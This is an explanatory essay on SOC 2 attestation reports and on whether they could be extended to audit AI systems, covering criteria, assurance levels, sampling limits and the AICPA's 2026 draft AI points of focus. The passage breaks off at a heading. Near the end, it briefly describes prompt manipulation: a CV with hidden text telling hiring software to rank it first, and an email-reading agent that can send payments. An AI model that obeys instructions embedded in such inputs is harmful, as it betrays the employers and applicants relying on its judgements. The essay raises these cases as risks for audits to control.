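# SOC 2 as a Model for Auditing AI Systems, and What a Disclosure Standard Would Need to Cover

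## What it means for an outsider to vouch for an AI system

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls over security and related matters. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the US professional body for accountants, owns the format and sets the standards behind it. Businesses use these reports to judge suppliers whose systems they cannot inspect, such as the cloud company that stores their data. Accountants, AI companies and lawmakers are now working out whether a similar report could cover AI. The AICPA is consulting on AI additions to SOC 2, and six AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

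Buyers, insurers and regulators must rely on what a company says about its own AI system unless somebody independent checks it. *A new frontier*, a Journal of Accountancy article by AICPA staff, who have an interest in accountants getting this work, gives an example from Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University. A large employer buys software that sorts job applications and wants to know that it does not systematically disfavour some protected group. The seller may have tested the software, but the employer has not, and developers rarely let customers check proprietary software. An insurer writing a policy on the product, or a regulator enforcing discrimination law, starts out knowing about as little as the employer.

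What an outsider examines depends on what counts as part of the system. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's files, to carry out a task over many steps. A deployment is a model or agent used in one particular setting, with its own instructions, data and users. The same model can sort applications well for a hospital and badly for a law firm, so a statement about "the AI" means little unless it names the version and the deployment.

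### The parties and the parts

In an attestation, an independent practitioner, or auditor, reports on whether a subject matter, or a company's statement about it, meets stated criteria. The main international standard for such work outside financial accounts is ISAE 3000, which the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, adopted as *ISAE (UK) 3000 (July 2020)*. Under that standard, every engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, which for AI will usually be the developer, answers for the subject matter. The practitioner examines it and gives a conclusion. The intended users are the people the auditor expects to use the report.

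According to ICAEW, the accountancy institute for England and Wales, either the responsible party or the users may hire the auditor, who must demonstrate independence in both cases. If a company plans to publish the report to an open-ended audience, ICAEW says the auditor should accept the job only if it can identify a typical user, because otherwise it cannot decide which criteria are suitable. This condition is awkward for AI because an employer choosing software and a member of the public worried about catastrophic misuse need different information about the same model.

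ICAEW's *Structuring Assurance Engagements* lists four elements besides the three parties: a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report. In the hiring example, the subject matter is how the software treats applicants, and the criteria include a rule for computing selection rates by sex and ethnic group. The developer applies the rule and states the result. The auditor then collects evidence, perhaps by redoing the calculation and tracing the data to its source. The auditor's written opinion covers whether the statement is free from material misstatement, meaning an error or omission big enough to affect users' decisions. If one part is wrong, the auditor can qualify the opinion ("except for" that part). If the problem is pervasive, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may have to disclaim any opinion.

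The developer has to do its own measuring before an outsider can vouch for its system. According to ICAEW guidance, an engagement has little point if management cannot support its own claim.

*New possibilities when performing attestation services* (Journal of Accountancy, 2022) describes an invented day care centre that illustrates ICAEW's point. The centre advertises that it exceeds the legal rules, with three carers for every eight small children instead of the required two for every ten. Customers and regulators want a report on whether the advertising is accurate. The accountant cannot give an opinion, because the managers have no reasonable basis for their assertion. Instead, the accountant carries out agreed-upon procedures, which means performing a specified set of checks and listing the findings without a conclusion. An AI company that advertises safety but does not test for it systematically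 would be in the same position.

### Suitable criteria

An auditor can only judge a system against something. The US wording is in the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a text of AICPA origin that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the regulator of listed companies' auditors, has kept in its own rulebook. It has four attributes:

- Relevance: the criteria bear on the subject matter. A score on general-knowledge questions is a poor criterion for software that sorts job applications.
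- Objectivity: they are free from bias. A test set that the developer picked because its model does well on it fails here.
- Measurability: competent people using the same criteria would ordinarily get materially similar results. Somebody has to define "wrong answer" before anyone counts wrong answers.
- Completeness: they leave out nothing that would alter the conclusion. An error rate for English alone may mislead a buyer whose staff work in Spanish.

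ISAE 3000 has a largely overlapping list (relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability), and the Journal of Accountancy (2016) reported that the AICPA built its current general attestation sections on ISAE 3000. The AICPA proposed revisions to those sections in February and March 2026. If it adopts them, they will apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026).

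Auditors can't vouch for many of the claims AI companies make about their products, because those claims can't be measured consistently. Under the PCAOB text, an auditor should not take on an engagement whose criteria are too subjective or vague to give reasonably consistent measurements. "Our model is safe" is too vague until someone specifies what it is safe from, who is using it and which test is used. Criteria that are unsuitable for a full examination are also unsuitable for a lighter, limited one. Under the Financial Reporting Council standard, an auditor can still report on the aspects that do have suitable criteria, perhaps with a clear statement that the report doesn't cover the rest.

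More than one set of criteria can be suitable for measuring the same thing. Both standards use customer satisfaction as the example. One company might count complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another might count repeat purchases within three months. Two AI developers could each obtain a clean opinion on "accuracy" while measuring different things, and a buyer could not compare their figures. Criteria that an expert body issues after public comment are presumed suitable, but the auditor must assess criteria that a company wrote for itself. Much of the case for a common standard rests on making figures comparable and using criteria that are already presumed suitable.

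### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors offer two levels of assurance, which a hurried reader can easily confuse. For reasonable assurance, which US accountants call an examination, the auditor gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, saying that "in our opinion" the statement is fairly presented. For limited assurance, or a review, the auditor does less work and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material misstatement.

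A limited engagement involves substantially less work than a full examination. The auditor may rely mostly on questions to staff and on whether trends look plausible, test fewer items, and use quarterly totals instead of monthly ones. The AICPA's draft rules for sustainability reports have a similar split. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed new sustainability information AT-C sections* (2026), an examiner must go beyond inquiry to understand the company's internal controls, while a reviewer may stop at inquiry.

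Neither limited nor reasonable assurance is defined by a number. The Financial Reporting Council standard allows limited assurance to range from just above "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. Because that range is so wide, the auditor has to summarise the work done. Reasonable assurance is also less than certainty, because auditors test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. For AI, I expect the summary of work to matter more to a careful buyer than the label.

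### Four kinds of outside check

People use "audit" for at least four different activities, and a reader can conclude something different from each.

| Check | Who does it | What comes out | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | An independent practitioner, in the US a certified public accountant | A written opinion for a stated date or period | The statement or the controls met the named criteria in all material respects |
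| Certification | A certification body, preferably one with accreditation (an authority's formal recognition that it is competent and impartial) | A certificate | The organisation or product met the scheme's requirements at the time of assessment |
| Technical evaluation or red-teaming | Researchers or specialist testers; red-teamers deliberately try to make the system fail | Test scores or a list of failures | The system behaved this way under these tests; other failures may exist |
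| Regulatory inspection | A government agency with legal powers | A finding, sometimes with an order or penalty | The agency did or did not find a breach of the rules it enforces |

Certificates vary widely. A management system certificate, such as one under the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, means that an organisation runs a defined set of governance processes, but it doesn't give an error rate for any product. The activities can also support one another. For example, an accounting firm may use red-teamers as its experts, provided it evaluates their competence and objectivity and takes responsibility for the opinion itself.

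Even specialists don't agree on the terms. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" only for retrospective checks of a system's outcomes and "assurance" for a broader, more constructive review that also covers how people built it. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware avoids "AI audit" because, she told the Journal of Accountancy, people confuse it with using AI in a financial audit. "Assurance" is also a difficult term to use because it is regulated in many places.

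### From financial audits to algorithmic ones

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, explain in detail how the accountants' pattern could apply to an algorithm. They acknowledge that the idea predates their paper, but they add a working procedure. All of them work for BABL AI, a firm that sells such audits and has used the procedure on hiring software.

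Their "criterion audit" is an independent evaluation of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or other framework. The criteria must be standard and public, the auditors must have training and accreditation, and at least some of the results must be public. The auditor first learns what the system does, then reviews documents the company submits against each criterion. The auditor next verifies the company's evidence, for instance by watching staff rerun a bias calculation. The auditor then publishes an opinion, and the system receives a certificate showing whether it passed, so the scheme combines attestation with certification.

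An auditor could instead test the system directly. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that this guards better against rubber-stamping, but they prefer to have the company test and the auditor verify, partly because auditors who run the tests may not be able to judge their own rigour impartially. The drawback is that the auditor starts from the tests the company chose.

Lam and colleagues applied their method to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. At minimum, the auditor must calculate whether a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups at different rates. Lam and colleagues added criteria on governance and risk assessment, including that someone with influence over product changes is accountable for bias. They argue that these rates depend on discretionary choices, such as whether "selected" means interviewed or hired, and that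 an auditor cannot trust the numbers without examining how the company made those choices. The law does not require a tool to pass the audit. An employer can comply by having a recent audit and publishing a summary, so a completed audit is not evidence that the tool is unbiased.

### Controls and metrics

Those criteria combine two kinds of claim, controls and metrics. A control is a policy, procedure or technical measure meant to keep a risk within bounds, such as requiring approval for changes to the model. A metric is a measured result about the system, such as the model giving a wrong answer 2% of the time.

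An auditor can check the control by sampling from a list of the year's changes and looking for the approvals. To check the metric, the auditor needs to know which questions the company asked, who decided what counted as wrong, and which version of the model answered. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a company may approve every change to a model that is wrong a fifth of the time. An opinion that the 2% figure is fairly stated doesn't establish that 2% is good enough, unless the criteria include a threshold.

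SOC 2 centres on controls, but the general attestation standards also permit assurance over measured performance. The PCAOB text lists both "performance measurements" and "systems and processes" among possible subject matters, and the Financial Reporting Council standard includes model wording for an opinion on key performance indicators. Assurance over non-financial information is already common. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023, 73% obtained outside assurance over at least part of it, according to figures from an AICPA affiliate cited in the Journal of Accountancy.

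The obstacles are more practical. In one ICAEW case study, a company asked its auditors about assurance over performance metrics in its published report. It could explain why it had chosen each metric and where the data came from, but it had not documented its methodology, and an auditor cannot check a number against an unwritten method. Auditing metrics also tends to require testing controls. If a developer computes its error rate from millions of logged answers, the auditor cannot recheck them all and will probably have to test the controls that keep the log complete.

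The reverse inference, from good controls to good results, is less certain. Kim and colleagues assess both controls and results because each is an incomplete signal of quality. They treat the influence of design and governance on a system's behavior as a widely accepted premise, and say that establishing the causal link would need long-term studies across many fields. A buyer who reads a clean opinion on controls as evidence of a low error rate is relying on that premise.

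## How a SOC 2 report is built and what it says

SOC 2 grew out of a problem in financial auditing. Suppose a health insurer pays another company to process its claims. The insurer's accounts depend on that company's figures, so the insurer's auditor needs evidence that the figures are right. The auditor could visit the claims processor and test its controls, but a processor with many clients would then have many auditors asking for its staff's time. Instead, the processor usually hired one accountant to examine its controls, and its clients' auditors all read the same report. *Replacing SAS 70* (Journal of Accountancy, 2010) uses this example to explain SAS 70, the US auditing standard that governed such examinations from 1992.

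SAS 70 covered only controls that affect clients' financial statements, but data centres and cloud companies also used it to reassure prospective customers, who worried most about security. Many large companies posted their reports online as a "seal of approval", according to *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011), a column from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors. The reports often gave customers little real assurance, because management decided which controls the auditor would examine and there was no standard list that might have exposed a missing one. Jay Heiser, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, complained in a statement carried by the trade publication ESJ (2010) that many providers treated SAS 70 as a certification, "which it is not".

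The AICPA replaced SAS 70 and made management put its own claims about its controls in writing. In 2011 it launched three kinds of report:

- SOC 1 covers controls that matter to customers' financial statements, which was SAS 70's proper job.
- SOC 2 covers controls over security and related matters, for readers who know something about the system.
- SOC 3 covers the same ground as SOC 2 in a short form, without the detailed tests, and a company may post it on its website.

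Companies still advertise SOC 2 reports as badges, and accountants have warned that "fast and easy" SOC work threatens their credibility, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Attestation* page.

### Scope, type and period

ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) is a convenient example because the company, a cloud hosting business based in Manchester, keeps a copy on its website. Its auditor, A-LIGN Assurance, examined the year from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025 and signed its opinion on 13 October 2025.

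As Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) explains, management first chooses which service the report will cover, which categories of criteria apply, which type of report to buy and, for a Type 2 report, how long a period to cover. ANS chose one service, which it calls its Managed Service Solution, and one category, security, so the auditor gives customers no opinion on whether ANS keeps its systems running as promised.

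In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion, as of a single date, on whether the company's description of its system matches what exists and whether the controls would meet the criteria if people followed them. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period, and a list of the auditor's tests and their results. If an AI developer introduced a procedure on Monday for approving model changes, it could in principle get a Type 1 report dated Tuesday, before anybody had used the procedure.

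The 2011 article gives no generally accepted minimum period for a Type 2 report. arc42's *SOC 2*, a page on a software-quality reference site, puts the minimum at three months and the usual length at six to twelve.

A company can't buy a cheaper, limited-assurance SOC 2 review. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) states in a footnote that the attestation standards prohibit reviews of internal control, so accountants may not perform one using these criteria. Every SOC 2 opinion therefore requires a full examination, although the amount of testing can vary a good deal.

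### The five categories

Security means protecting information and systems against unauthorised access, unauthorised disclosure and damage. The other four categories are optional:

- Availability: customers can reach and use the system as the company promised. The category sets no minimum level of uptime.
- Processing integrity: processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised.
- Confidentiality: the company protects information that it has designated as confidential, such as a customer's trade secrets.
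- Privacy: the company collects, uses, keeps, discloses and disposes of personal information in line with its stated objectives.

The AICPA text lets an auditor report on any category, alone or in combination, although guides such as arc42's describe security as mandatory. The difference matters little in practice because every category requires the "common criteria", which are also the complete set of criteria for security.

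Processing integrity is the category closest to what a buyer of AI wants to know. The AICPA describes it partly as whether a system achieves its purpose without error. But the auditor's opinion is still about controls, and the report does not have to give an error rate.

### The common criteria and COSO

The common criteria come in nine groups, CC1 to CC9. The first five are based on an internal control framework by COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a joint body of US accounting and finance associations. Listed US companies commonly use the framework to evaluate their controls over financial reporting. The framework has 17 principles. The AICPA turned each one into a criterion and added 16 more that expand on principle 12, which is about putting policies into action.

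| Group | What the criteria cover | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 Control environment | Ethics, board oversight, reporting lines, competence, accountability | COSO principles 1–5 |
| CC2 Communication and information | Getting reliable information to staff and outsiders who need it | COSO principles 13–15 |
| CC3 Risk assessment | Setting objectives and identifying what threatens them, including fraud and change | COSO principles 6–9 |
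| CC4 Monitoring | Checking that controls still work and reporting weaknesses | COSO principles 16–17 |
| CC5 Control activities | Choosing controls and writing them into policy | COSO principles 10–12 |
| CC6 Access | Who can get into systems, data and buildings | Added by the AICPA |
| CC7 System operations | Detecting, handling and recovering from incidents | Added by the AICPA |
| CC8 Change management | Authorising, testing and approving changes | Added by the AICPA |
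| CC9 Risk mitigation | Business disruption and suppliers | Added by the AICPA |

Just over half of the criteria in a security report concern how a company is run in general. Most of these would carry over to an AI developer almost unchanged, since any company can have a weak board or unclear reporting lines. For the same reason, they help little in judging whether a model behaves well.

The AICPA lists considerations, called points of focus, under each criterion to guide companies and auditors. For CC8.1, the single criterion on change management, these include testing and approving changes before release and having a process for emergency changes. An auditor does not have to assess whether the company addresses every point.

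The AICPA can update the points of focus without changing the criteria, and did so in 2022. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), the new points covered software patches and, because of the rise in ransomware, threats to data recovery. The AICPA is taking comments until mid-January 2027 on a further update, which includes its proposed AI additions.

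### Commitments and the system description

Many of the criteria end with the words "to meet the entity's objectives". One of these, CC6.4, requires a company to restrict physical access to its facilities to authorised people. In a SOC 2 examination, the objectives are the company's commitments to its customers and the system requirements that follow from those commitments, the law and industry guidelines. Commitments can appear in contracts, service level agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice.

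A company therefore helps set the standard the auditor judges it against. One hosting company might promise to restore service within an hour and another within two days, and both could get clean opinions on availability. This matters more for AI, because few promises about a model's behaviour are customary yet. A developer that commits only to "testing models before release" gives its auditor very little to hold it to.

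The reader can at least see what the company promised. Management must describe its system according to the AICPA's nine description criteria. According to *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019), by Plante Moran, an accounting firm that performs these examinations, one criterion that was new at the time requires the company to state its principal service commitments and system requirements. EY adds that under the AICPA's 2022 guidance, pointing the reader to a description published elsewhere is often not enough.

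The other criterion that Plante Moran discusses requires the company to disclose the nature, timing, extent and outcome of significant incidents during the period. It covers incidents that arose from ineffective controls and led to a significant failure to meet commitments. Plante Moran expects most of these to have required public disclosure or a regulatory filing, materially affected operations or reputation, or led to sanctions. A company could therefore leave a series of small failures out of the description.

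ANS's description covers its infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures, and reports no significant incidents. Two of its statements seem to conflict. ANS lists the encryption of customer data among its security commitments, but under the heading "Data" it writes that it "does not manage any customer data". There may be a simple explanation, such as customers keeping control of data on systems that ANS helps to run, but a prospective customer would still want to ask.

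Management also signs an assertion. ANS's management confirmed, to the best of its knowledge and belief, that the description presents the system as it existed, that the controls were suitably designed, and that they operated effectively. The auditor's opinion covers the same three points in nearly the same words. Because management signs first, the company can't later present the claims as the auditor's alone.

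### Matching controls to criteria

Next, management lists the controls it relies on to meet each criterion. The criteria do not prescribe specific controls, and in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the AICPA (2022) contrasted them with frameworks that do. Under the AICPA's approach, a company identifies its objectives, works out what threatens them and designs controls that reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

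For change management, ANS lists controls such as having management approve changes before implementation, having a colleague review code before release, testing each change, and keeping earlier code in case a change has to be reversed. Another company could meet the same criterion, CC8.1, with a weekly committee. The auditor has to judge whether the chosen controls are suitably designed, so management can't just list whatever it already does. But two companies with clean opinions may have quite different safeguards, and a buyer has to read the list of controls to learn what they are.

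One control can also support several criteria. ANS requires staff to acknowledge its handbook and code of conduct every year and counts this control under three criteria, two on the control environment and one on internal communication.

### What falls to suppliers and customers

The only primary infrastructure ANS lists for its system is Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. A-LIGN did not examine Azure because ANS used the carve-out method, under which a company names an important supplier, called a subservice organisation, and leaves the supplier's controls out of the examination. ANS lists the controls it assumes Azure has, such as guards at the data centre and quarterly reviews of who may enter. A-LIGN states that it has not evaluated them.

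Under the alternative, the inclusive method, the auditor also tests the supplier's controls and reports the results. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that under a carve-out, the auditor still has to determine whether the company's monitoring of its supplier is appropriate. ANS's monitoring includes reading its suppliers' attestation reports. A customer who wants to assess Azure's controls as well as ANS's has to get Azure's report too.

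The same difficulty would be more serious for many AI products. A company that sells an AI agent built on another developer's model could carve out the developer, and the examination would then cover the rest of the product but not the model that produces its answers.

ANS also lists seven "complementary user entity controls", which are things its customers must do for its own controls to work. These include telling ANS immediately about suspected breaches, supervising how their staff use the service, and keeping their own disaster recovery plans. A-LIGN's opinion depends on customers doing their part, but A-LIGN did not check whether any of them do, so a buyer who has not read the list may be relying on safeguards that nobody operates.

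### Tests and exceptions

A-LIGN describes four methods of testing. It asked staff about a control (inquiry), watched them carry it out (observation), examined documents and system settings (inspection), or repeated the control itself (re-performance). In a Type 2 report, the auditor lists each control beside the test and its result. Most of the results in ANS's report read "No exceptions noted". An exception means the auditor found that the control did not work as described.

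An audit's findings can depend heavily on which tests the auditor runs, as ANS's handbook control shows. A-LIGN asked the head of compliance whether staff had to acknowledge the handbook every year, and checked that the handbook included the requirement. It noted no exceptions in either test. It then looked for signed acknowledgements from a sample of 25 current employees and found none. If it had run only the first two tests, it would have passed a control that, as far as the sample shows, nobody was following.

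ANS responded that it asks employees to do this in their annual review and that "gaps often occur due to sickness and maternity", but such absences can hardly explain 25 out of 25. A-LIGN did not examine the separate part of the report that contains management's responses.

### The opinion

A-LIGN nevertheless gave an unqualified opinion, meaning one without reservations. It concluded that "in all material respects" the description was accurate and the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively. The opinion itself does not mention the handbook.

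An auditor can give an unqualified opinion despite a failed control, because the opinion is about whether the controls, taken together, were good enough for the company to meet its commitments. ANS had other controls under the same criterion, including background checks, a signed acknowledgement from each new employee and yearly conduct reviews, and A-LIGN found no exceptions in those. Missing signatures on a handbook are also less serious than a security breach. A-LIGN may well have reasoned this way. But a reader who sees only the word "unqualified" will miss the exception and can't judge whether it matters.

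The auditor obtains reasonable assurance that the controls in turn provided reasonable assurance that the company met its commitments. A-LIGN therefore did not conclude that ANS kept every promise it made to customers. It also warns that controls may become inadequate as conditions change, so its opinion should not be extended past July 2025.

A-LIGN also restricts use of the report to ANS, its current and prospective customers and business partners, their advisers and regulators, provided they understand such things as the service, the criteria and the limits of internal control. The 2011 Journal of Accountancy article explains that readers without that knowledge might misunderstand the report. ANS's copy is marked "Commercial in Confidence" even though it is on the company's website.

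Applied to AI, the restriction would prevent members of the public who worry about a dangerous model from reading the report. They could read a SOC 3 report, but it would omit the list of tests, where the exception in ANS's case appears.

### How much 25 clean samples can show

A-LIGN tested whether ANS approved changes by inspecting the tickets for "a sample" of changes, and noted no exceptions. It does not give the sample size alongside that test. The size matters because a smaller sample is more likely to miss unapproved changes.

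Suppose the company's control is that a senior engineer approves every change to its model before the change goes live. The auditor picks 25 of the year's changes at random and finds an approval for each. Let p be the true share of changes that went live without approval. The chance that one randomly chosen change has its approval is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all do is about (1 − p)^n when the company made many more changes than the auditor sampled. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

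p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an auditor tests n samples and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 11% for n = 25 and 5% for n = 60. A company that skipped approval for about 110 of its 1,000 changes in a year would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing a 25-sample test, and one with a 2% failure rate would pass about 60% of the time. To lower the bound to 1%, the auditor would need 299 samples with no failures.

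The same formula applies when every item in a sample fails. If A-LIGN chose its 25 ANS employees at random and all 25 signatures were missing, then we can say with 95% confidence that at least 89% of staff had not signed.

SOC 2 does not prescribe this formula, which only illustrates the limits of sampling. Auditors also use what they learn from other tests. If the company's software blocks any change that lacks an approval, the auditor can inspect the setting and try to bypass it. This may provide better evidence than checking another 35 tickets.

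The formula is too generous in assuming that the auditor samples from a complete list. If an engineer changes the model without opening a ticket, the change won't appear in a list of tickets. To catch it, the auditor has to start from a record of what went live and work back to the approvals. For an AI company, somebody also has to decide what counts as a change. New model weights clearly do. Edited instructions to the model, or a new data source that it can search, may alter its behaviour just as much, but a procedure written for software could easily fail to cover them.

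### SOC 2+, SOC for Cybersecurity and ISAE 3000

In a "SOC 2+" report, the auditor applies another body's criteria alongside the AICPA's. The Cloud Security Alliance (2022), an industry body, drafted a model report of this kind with input from the AICPA, adding criteria from its own Cloud Controls Matrix. SOC for Cybersecurity, which the AICPA introduced in 2017, differs more from SOC 2. According to *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), any kind of organisation can have one, it generally covers the whole organisation's cybersecurity programme, and the report is suitable for general readers. Management cannot carve out suppliers, because it is responsible for every control in the programme, no matter who operates it. The report does not include the auditor's list of tests. ISAE 3000 is more general than either and contains no security criteria. An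 auditor can apply the Trust Services Criteria under it and, unlike in SOC 2, can choose to give only limited assurance.

An AI standard could borrow different features from these formats. SOC 2+ shows that an existing report could cover AI criteria without the AICPA having to rewrite its own criteria first. SOC for Cybersecurity's rule against carve-outs would suit AI products that depend on someone else's model, though a small company might struggle to answer for the controls of a very large supplier.

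### The 2026 proposals

The AICPA's proposed revisions to its general attestation standards would also affect SOC 2. These standards, whose sections carry the prefix AT-C, have three layers. AT-C 105 applies to every attestation engagement. The 200 series has sections for different levels of service, including AT-C 205 for examinations and AT-C 210 for reviews. The 300 series adds rules for particular subjects, including SOC 1 in AT-C 320. A-LIGN performed ANS's SOC 2 examination under AT-C 105 and 205.

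On 26 February 2026 the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed revisions to AT-C 105, 205 and 210, along with two new sections on sustainability information. On 25 March it proposed matching amendments to six other sections. According to the Journal of Accountancy, companies want assurance on more kinds of non-financial information, and accountants have been filling gaps in the attestation standards with guidance from other standards. The board worries that this leads to inconsistent practice. It has drafted subject-specific sections for sustainability but none for AI, so an AI examination would fall under the general rules.

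The board asked for comments by 30 June 2026. In early December the Journal of Accountancy's attestation page still listed the proposals but no final standard. If the board adopts them, they would take effect in 2029, though auditors may use them earlier if they adopt the related sections together. The first SOC 2 reports with AI criteria could therefore come out under the present rules.

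## The case for extending SOC 2 to AI

Business buyers already ask their suppliers for SOC 2 reports, so the AICPA and many audit firms want to add AI risks to that report instead of persuading everyone to adopt a new one. *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026) reports that large buyers increasingly rely on these audits to assess suppliers' security. Phil Venables, a former head of information security at Google Cloud, has called for "a SOC 2 for AI agents", a standard that buyers would find familiar and could act on. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, quotes Venables in its marketing.

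The large AI suppliers already have SOC 2 reports, so an AI extension could build on existing examinations. According to stateofai.pages.dev, an unsigned reference site and so a weak source, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Salesforce had Type 2 reports as of April 2026, though these generally excluded consumer products. The site lists the scope of OpenAI's report as security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, which leaves out processing integrity, the category closest to whether a system gives correct results. Even with an AI extension, a company could still choose its categories so that the auditor never considers accuracy.

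Accountants also work under rules that other testers lack. A certified public accountant must be independent of the client and can lose a licence for breaking the profession's rules, whereas a red-teaming start-up may answer only to its customers. The National Law Review's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*, which presents the view of the US and Canadian accounting bodies, makes this argument and suggests that the profession could extend SOC reports to AI. Accounting firms would still have to hire people who can test models, because the profession's rules don't provide that expertise.

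Adding AI to a SOC 2 audit should cost least for a company that already has a report. If the maker of the hiring software gets one every year, its auditor already tests who can change the software, how staff respond to incidents and whether managers review suppliers. The auditor could extend those tests to changes in the model's instructions, to incidents in which the software ranked applicants wrongly, and to the developer that supplies the underlying model. AAFCPAs' *How SaaS and AI Companies Benefit from SOC 2 Examinations* (2026), an accounting firm's pitch to such companies, promises documentation of model governance and data management that buyers can evaluate consistently.

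### What accountants stand to gain

Most of the people who make this case would earn money from it. In June 2025 PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, announced Assurance for AI, which it described as independent assurance and related services to give businesses confidence that they design, deploy and operate AI responsibly (PwC, 2025). BDO's *From AI innovation to AI Assurance* advises service providers to move from SOC 2 to "SOC 2+", in which an auditor applies extra criteria, and BDO offers to help them do it. Schellman, a US accounting firm that specialises in technology audits, lists SOC reports, certification under the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and AI red-teaming among its services.

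Auditors also have a defensive motive for extending SOC 2 to AI. Software vendors now promise quicker and cheaper SOC reports, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*. An examination that requires knowledge of AI would be harder to sell on price. The podcast episode *AIUC-1*, which features an AIUC co-founder and a Schellman auditor, pitches the new certification as impossible to commoditise because an agent either passes thousands of tests or doesn't.

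These firms know better than most what buyers ask for, and their argument isn't wrong just because they have an interest in it. But their interest gives them a reason to prefer additions that accountants can examine with existing methods, most of which are for examining controls.

### The October 2026 draft criteria

The AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group published a draft of new Trust Services Criteria in late October 2026. The draft reorganises the criteria in general and separately adds points of focus on AI, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026).

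The reorganisation would combine criteria that overlap, drop those that companies no longer need, add requirements in areas that need more attention and make the wording consistent. Amy Pawlicki, the AICPA's vice-president for assurance and advisory innovation, said the aim was to make reports easier to use and let the criteria adapt as technology changes. Later, in early December, the AICPA and its sister body CIMA put Pawlicki in charge of AI coordination (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki*).

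Umesh names seven AI topics among the new points of focus. The risks and controls in this table illustrate the topics and are not the AICPA's wording.

| Topic in the draft | Kind of risk | A control that a company might show its auditor |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Nobody answers for what a model does | A named executive approves each new use of AI |
| Model monitoring | A model gets worse after release because its inputs have changed | Staff score a sample of outputs every month and report any decline |
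| Prompt manipulation | A job applicant hides text in a CV telling the software to rank it first | The company filters incoming documents and limits what the model can do alone |
| Data poisoning | An attacker plants misleading material in the training data | The company records where each dataset came from and screens it |
| Disclosure of AI-generated outputs | A customer takes a machine's answer for a person's | The product labels text that a model wrote |
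| Management of training data | A company trains on customer files without permission | Staff check a register of permissions before each training run |
| Automated decision-making | Software rejects applicants and no person ever looks | A recruiter reviews a sample of rejections, and applicants can appeal |

Several of these go beyond what a security audit usually covers. Firewalls and passwords offer little protection against prompt manipulation, for example, because the attacker uses an ordinary input such as a CV or an email. A company could also have excellent security and still let software reject people without review.

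The AICPA is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). If it approves the draft, the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. If a company's reporting year begins on 1 January 2028, its auditor couldn't finish testing until the end of that year, and buyers would probably see the report in early 2029. A supplier that wants to advertise the new criteria could use them sooner, because the draft allows early adoption. Some guides from earlier in 2026, including an August note from the Cloud Security Alliance, are out of date because they state that the AICPA has proposed nothing on AI.

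### Why it matters that AI enters as points of focus

A company can skip a point of focus and still get a clean opinion if its controls materially meet the criteria, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, an accounting firm's summary of the AICPA's existing guidance.

How much it matters that a company ignores prompt manipulation depends on its product. A company whose chatbot answers questions from its own staff and can't take any action could reasonably argue that the risk is small. But suppose a company sells an agent that reads incoming email and can send payments. Anybody who emails the agent could try to give it instructions, so a risk assessment that overlooked this would be seriously deficient. That company's auditor ought to qualify the opinion, because the company has failed the underlying criterion on identifying risks.

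The rule therefore works well if the auditor understands the technology. An auditor who doesn't may accept the second company's risk assessment as readily as the first's, and nothing in the criteria would require the auditor to question it. A criterion that required companies to protect AI systems against manipulated inputs would make that mistake less likely.

A buyer can't tell from an unqualified opinion whether the auditor considered AI at all. The wording could be the same for a company that addressed all seven topics and for one that addressed none because it persuaded its auditor that they didn't matter. The buyer would have to read the list of controls and notice which AI controls are missing. Few people can do that without a checklist, and the points of focus could at least serve as one.

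The AICPA has good reasons for its approach. SOC 2 also covers data centres and payroll companies that may use little or no AI, and a compulsory AI criterion would be a nuisance for them. Points of focus are also easier to revise than criteria, which helps because AI techniques change quickly. An optional sixth category for AI, alongside availability and privacy, would spare companies that don't use AI and still give buyers an explicit opinion. But a company with poor AI controls could leave it out, as many companies now leave out processing integrity.

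### The draft description criteria

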